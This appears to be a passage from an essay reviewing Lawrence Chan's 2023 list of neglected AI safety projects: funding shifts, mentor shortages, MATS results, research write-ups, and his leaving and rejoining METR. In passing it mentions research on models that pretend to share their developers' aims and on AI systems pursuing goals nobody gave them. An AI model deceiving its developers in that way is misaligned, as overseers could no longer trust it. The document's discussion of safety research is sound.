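| OpenAI Foundation | none given | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | none given | $30M | $100M |
| SFF | about $20M a year | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | none given | $10M | $20M |
| Manifund | $1.9M available | $6M | $6M |
| LTFF | $5–10M a year | no recent report | closing |

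Many of the 2026 figures are announced plans or projections from half a year's giving, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another. If the figures are roughly right, Coefficient Giving's share of the listed total will fall from about three-quarters in 2025 to a little over half in 2026. Its influence over what the field works on has shrunk relative to that of other funders.

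The early funders had already lost some political ground. Berger reported less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023, and a better organised lobby against regulation. Chan had expected new donors and governments to crowd out the early funders, but Berger was describing opposition to the policies those funders supported.

The new funders are also relevant to Chan's question about funders with different beliefs. Schmidt Sciences, funded like Schmidt Futures by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, pays for academic safety research, but its wider AI programme also aims to speed up progress in AI capabilities. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on the success of OpenAI, whose models safety researchers need to criticise. Researchers have more funders to choose from than in 2023, but their independence from the AI industry has not grown as much.

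Funders now have more money available, but they disagree about what is scarce. Coefficient Giving says it is short of staff time. EA Funds argues that the field has too few organisations able to spend the money, and that a new one may not get started without a first grant of $25,000. Parikh doubts that time for evaluation is the main limit, and would rather have people who notice important ideas that others overlook. Coefficient Giving was recruiting grantmakers when it made its case, and EA Funds was raising money for new organisations, so each had a reason to emphasise the shortage it did.

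### Senior researchers and mentors

Chan thought the community was very good at attracting students but had too few experienced researchers to supervise them and lead teams. He thought programmes did a great job of interesting young people in AI safety, a fairly decent job of teaching them technical skills and a mediocre job of finding them a first research project through schemes such as MATS. Few then moved into full-time research jobs, which he blamed mainly on a lack of supervision. An organisation with nobody free to manage a beginner can't easily hire one, even if it has the money. Beginners also had few well-defined projects to do alone, and many applied only to programmes with "AI safety" in the name, although most of the field's older researchers had come by other routes.

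One of his two remedies was to recruit senior academics and research engineers. He thought professors would listen more readily to other professors than to enthusiastic students, so people with academic credentials should make the introductions. Academics also need research that their own discipline will recognise, and publishing early results from a research agenda would show them that it can produce papers. For engineers, he wanted engineering-heavy projects with a clear explanation of how they help with safety. Chan considered returning to his own PhD to help with this recruiting. He guessed that a student could have the most influence at a university with few safety researchers, where professors and labmates might not otherwise come across the subject.

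The other remedy was to use existing supervision to help junior people. Universities have plenty of it, so Chan suggested encouraging promising researchers to do PhDs and paying for more academic internships. He also wanted fellowships that lead straight to jobs at safety organisations, and more mentoring from senior researchers in the field.

However, a good academic supervisor may care about different problems, and Chan was unsure how much such mentoring was worth. He also did not know how one senior recruit compared with many junior ones. He even doubted that the junior project was worth doing, because many impressive researchers had succeeded without anything like MATS, and the most capable young people might still be doing fine.

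MATS's later record looks much better than Chan's description. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* counts 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors over four years, with about 80% of alumni working in AI safety or security. MATS now gives 75% for those who took part before 2026. But MATS chooses its fellows carefully, and these figures don't show how many would have found such jobs anyway. They are good evidence that selected people who get close supervision usually stay in the field, but we can learn little from them about the people MATS turned away or the other programmes Chan had in mind.

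Supervision has remained scarce. In late 2024 Chan observed that progress in AI was drawing more and more people into the field while mentors were turning to their own research, so the field had less capacity to judge newcomers individually. A year later, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and concluded that the lack of senior supervisors was making organisations extremely selective. AI tools made this worse by raising the standard junior researchers had to meet. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which draws on a conversation with one of MATS's directors, identifies research management as a substantial bottleneck. Few people combine knowledge of the research with management experience and strong interpersonal skills.

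Much of this evidence comes from MATS, which has a stake in the subject. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of published work on hiring, also concludes that senior people are scarce, but warns that many sources are outdated or unreliable. The shortage also affects grantmaking, where Muehlhauser can hire only so many early-career staff before he needs more managers.

### Papers, project lists and blog posts

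Newcomers would need less of a mentor's time if they could learn more by reading. Chan complained that in 2022 the best way to understand much AI safety research was to hang out at lunch in Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley. People elsewhere missed this research, and good results got lost because nobody wrote them up clearly. He proposed finding projects with promising early results, managing them through their last stage and turning them into proper papers.

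He had already done this, to varying degrees, for the paper on the network that learned modular addition, its follow-up on universality, the causal scrubbing posts and the ARC Evals report. He thought much of his value over the previous year and a half had come from such work. The follow-up, by Bilal Chughtai, Chan and Neel Nanda, has 144 citations according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. Citations don't measure the value of the write-up separately from that of the research, and nobody knows which of the four projects would have appeared without Chan. Still, this is first-hand evidence from several teams, which is more than he had for most of his other proposals.

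Another project was to write lists of concrete projects and research agendas, which set out an area's open problems and possible ways to attack them. Chan believed that mechanistic interpretability had become so popular partly because Nanda, Callum McDougall and others had published many project ideas and introductory materials. He knew of no such list for tests of dangerous capabilities, or for research on models that pretend to share their developers' aims. This comparison gives his view some support, but interpretability had other attractions, such as small models that a student can study cheaply.

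Chan would have started with one of two areas, doing research in it himself. One was experimental work on eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows even when training has not rewarded it for doing so) and on how models behave in situations unlike their training. The other was high-stakes reliability, or avoiding failures when even one could be disastrous. It includes relaxed adversarial training, in which researchers look for general conditions that would make a model misbehave, without having to produce an actual input that does so.

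Chan was reluctant to encourage beginners to write research agendas, because many had done so without knowing their subject well enough. He suggested that they first complete, at minimum, an academic review of a related area and one project good enough for a conference paper. Even that might be too low a bar, since he also asked whether anyone but the best researchers in an area could add much to its agenda. A poor agenda can waste the time of everyone who follows it, and newcomers are least able to tell that it is poor.

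Funders have since taken on some of this work. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited researchers to prepare for AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. The accompanying request for proposals made at least $40 million available and listed the research directions that Open Philanthropy's staff considered most promising. A funded agenda gives academics a stronger reason to change direction than a list on a forum. It also gives the funder more say over what they study, which is in some tension with Chan's wish for a less centralised field.

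The last project, writing blog posts, was mostly for Chan's own satisfaction, though he thought that writing things down and then discussing them with people was a good way to get things done in this community. He expected his readers to be mainly other alignment researchers. One of his unfinished drafts argued that several popular ways of adjusting a trained language model are nearly equivalent in theory. They all make the model favour answers that score well, and Chan suspected that people who thought the methods very different were imagining that some push the model much harder towards high scores than others. Another draft argued for "related work" sections, which explain how a paper relates to other people's research. He did not know how much his earlier posts had achieved, or whether the people he was writing for would read new ones.

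## Responses, and what Chan did next

Chan invited anyone who wanted to work on one of the projects to get in touch or leave a comment. The post drew four comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, and one commenter took up the invitation. Gavin, from the research group Arb, wrote on 7 September 2023 that Arb had recently written up some work for the researcher Alex Turner and submitted it to a conference. He said Arb was happy to do the same for others, or to mentor people who wanted to offer such a service. Chan had worried that write-ups might take time away from research, and a hired writer leaves the researcher free to carry on. However, Arb's work for Turner was only one example, reported by the group selling the service.

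The other comments had less substance. Vaidehi Agarwalla thanked Chan because it was useful to hear which gaps a technical person noticed, as opposed to a full-time community builder. A reader called utilistrutil praised the writing. The forum's SummaryBot posted an automatic summary that covered all nine projects but left out nearly all of Chan's "core uncertainties", his belief that money given now does more good than money given later, and his warning that he was probably wrong about many facts. Anyone who read only the summary would have thought his advice was firmer than it was.

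Nobody in that thread disputed any of the post's projects, estimates or five beliefs. Chan had sought feedback before publishing, though, and thanked seven people by name for it. They included Ajeya Cotra, whose workload was his main evidence that Open Philanthropy was short of staff, and Caleb Parikh of EA Funds. They may not have agreed with him or checked his numbers, and his guess about Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety was still too high.

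Chan later reported that other people had told him the post was also valuable to them as an example of somebody thinking through a career, though that was not his main purpose in writing it.

### Ten months away

Chan left ARC Evals around the middle of October 2023 and rejoined it, by then renamed METR, in August 2024. He had written that he would most likely do technical research if he left, and he mostly did. He worked on ambitious mechanistic interpretability, which led to the papers on compact proofs and on computation in superposition. He also managed late-stage projects and helped write papers, some of them for METR. He stayed involved with the LTFF as a part-time fund manager, not as its chair.

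Chan could have done some of this without leaving. He had mentioned in passing in the 2023 post that helping to finish projects was already a large part of his job at ARC Evals. After he left, he did some of the same work for the organisation from outside.

Chan also organised a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest academic conferences in the field. He says it counts as bringing in senior academics "if you squint". The room was so full that fire regulations kept people out, and the workshop was fairly well received, but he was not sure how much it had done for AI safety.

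His doubt is reasonable. A full room shows that machine learning researchers were curious about interpretability, which Chan himself said was already popular. The project would have achieved what he wanted only if some of the experienced people in the room took up safety research or started supervising others who did, and attendance figures can't show whether that happened. Other organisations had been trying more selective approaches before he wrote the list. The Center for AI Safety had run a fellowship for philosophy professors and senior PhD students, and Constellation had held a series of workshops for AI researchers. Such programmes reach fewer people, but it is easier to find out what the participants did afterwards.

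### A change of views, March 2024

Five months after leaving, Chan posted *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*, a set of notes comparing his opinions on AI and AI safety (AIS) with those he held when he began his PhD in the autumn of 2018. Several of the notes are relevant to the list.

The most personal of these concerns what he was good at. In 2018 he had expected to contribute through technical thinking and proving theorems, and had considered himself unsuited to technical writing or to finishing projects. By 2024 he thought most of his value over the previous two years or so had come from technical writing and finishing projects. He had already credited them with a lot of his value in the 2023 post, so this was a somewhat stronger version of an existing view. This is his own estimate, but it supplies some of the information about personal fit that he had kept out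 of the list, and it favours paper writing over the interpretability research he had put first.

He had also become fairly confident that academia was not a good place for him to do research. He had listed returning to his PhD as an option, but mainly as a way to recruit others. A student who dislikes the research side of a PhD could still recruit people, though doing a PhD for that purpose would be slow and roundabout.

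The 2023 post gave no numbers and described Chan's timelines only as "relatively short". In the note, Chan said that human-level AI would probably arrive by 2035, whereas in 2018 his median guess would have been between 2050 and 2060. He also estimated that the field had grown from perhaps 20 full-time safety researchers in 2018 to between 300 and 1,000. On those figures, even if all 20 had stayed, they would have made up between 2 and 7 percent of the field in 2024. A field that grows this quickly will be short of experienced supervisors unless it can bring them in from elsewhere, however well it treats its newcomers.

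In research, Chan had moved towards quick experiments and away from theory. He thought academic machine learning theory had been close to useless for safety, as had most of his own early work on how machines might learn human values. He had once believed interpretability was probably infeasible in the time available and was now unsure. His opinion of tests for dangerous capabilities had changed more. In 2018 he expected them to be "basically useless" for very advanced AI, but he now saw them as an important tool of governance. He held this view when he no longer worked at METR, which does this kind of work.

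One reader replied that these changes closely matched those of the average person working to reduce such risks in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that the note could almost serve as a summary of them. Chan agreed that this was roughly right. If his opinions move with those of his colleagues, their agreement adds less support to his list than it would if they had reached the same views independently.

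Chan had removed some of his beliefs about the leading AI companies from the note. When asked why, he said he did not want to risk annoying METR by including them without checking with its communications staff, and that checking was not worth their time. So his public remarks on some subjects were incomplete even while he was away.

### Leaving as a mistake

Chan gives his fullest verdict on the 2023 post in a short self-review. It is undated, but his Alignment Forum profile lists it above two other self-reviews, which he dates to late 2024 and late December 2024. He therefore probably wrote it around the end of December 2024, about four months after he returned to METR.

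Chan wrote that leaving had been a mistake in hindsight, though it made sense given what he knew at the time. He explained that the projects he left to work on were interesting, but that his ideas about interpretability in 2023 "weren't that great" and the workshop had uncertain benefits. He said he had also underestimated METR's resources and how much he could do there.

He does not explain what was wrong with the interpretability ideas. Both papers he names rely heavily on mathematical proof, and in the March 2024 note he had said that good conceptual work looks more like many small experiments and proof sketches than like proving very hard theorems. This may partly explain his disappointment, but that is a guess. The papers also made progress on questions he had listed, so his disappointment may have more to do with how much those questions matter for safety than with the quality of the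 results.

Chan's claim that the choice made sense beforehand fits one half of his explanation better than the other. Nobody could have known in October 2023 how much a research programme or a workshop would achieve. But he could more easily have found out what METR had to offer him, because he worked there and could have asked. He seems to recognise this, since he writes that, realistically, he would have told his past self to make better use of his position at METR and given him a list of projects to do there.

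There is some reason for caution about this verdict. Chan had rejoined METR by the time he gave it, so he had an obvious reason to think well of the organisation. The verdict also depends on what he would have achieved in those ten months had he stayed, which nobody can check. On the other hand, he was criticising his own decision in public and was specific about what he had misjudged.

### What one departure can and cannot tell other people

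The self-review is much narrower than a retraction of the list. Chan tried three of the nine projects, one of them only loosely. He did not go to work at Open Philanthropy, raise money for another funder or chair the LTFF, so his experience is no evidence about whether those would have been worthwhile. When he considered what he would have written for himself in 2023 with later knowledge, he named two entries to replace, neither of them ambitious interpretability.

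He was also giving up unusually useful work, since his team was helping to shape Anthropic's safety policy. A capable researcher with a less useful job, or no job in the field, would give up much less by taking on the same interpretability project. The project could therefore be a good choice for that person but a poor one for Chan, even if both did it equally well.

Still, the result exposes a weakness in the list as career advice. To decide whether to move, a person has to compare what they would achieve on the new project with what they would achieve by staying. Chan makes a general case for each project, but what a person would achieve on it also depends on whether they are good at the work. His entries don't address what they would achieve by staying, because the post's premise is that Chan is not at ARC Evals, which excludes any project he could have taken on there.

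Chan was listing neglected work, so it was fair to leave out what he might do by staying at ARC Evals. But some readers took the post as a model of career thinking, and for that it needed a tenth entry on staying, as detailed as the other nine. His advice to his past self amounts to adding that entry.

### The revised list and later work

Chan would have made two changes to the list, one towards government and the other towards teaching. He would have replaced recruiting senior academics with getting involved in AI policy through the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks. He could hardly have suggested this in September 2023, because Britain and the United States only announced the first such institutes that November. But the change does fill a gap. As an LTFF manager, Chan had said that he wanted to see more well-thought-out governance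 projects, yet none of the nine entries was about policy, which was already his job at ARC Evals.

He would have replaced blog posts in general with posts that teach, so that people in the field share the same basic knowledge. This aim is clearer than the original entry's, and it answers his question about whom the posts were for. His reviews of his own older posts suggest how quickly such writing can become dated. One post urged new researchers to test their ideas against reality as soon as possible. He thought it had held up well, but by December 2024 he would no longer have actively recommended it, because the field had become much more experimental and several others had published the same advice.

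Chan also regretted calling his first project "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability, and was sorry that a quickly written list had become the main reference for the term. He would have preferred a neutral name, such as "rigorous model internals", explained in its own post. The word "ambitious" encourages people to take sides before they have heard the argument, because it implies either that the alternatives are timid or that the project is unrealistic. A footnote in Chan's post cites an earlier discussion that used the more neutral terms "fundamental" and "applied" interpretability. He had also begun a separate piece setting out the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's case for the ambitious version, with which he broadly agreed, but it was among the drafts he never had time to finish.

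Chan has since written more of the teaching posts he recommended. By November 2026, his LessWrong profile (LawrenceC) showed a short series on the history of deep learning theory, the field that tries to explain mathematically why trained networks work on data they have not seen. One instalment covers a 2016 paper that he says, admitting he exaggerates, killed the classical version of the field. Another post examines a paper that claimed to have worked out the size of several companies' secret models.

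The same profile lists METR among his former employers and says he is "currently at Cal OES", the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. A state law signed in September 2025 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to that office. The profile does not give Chan's role there or say whether he works on those reports.
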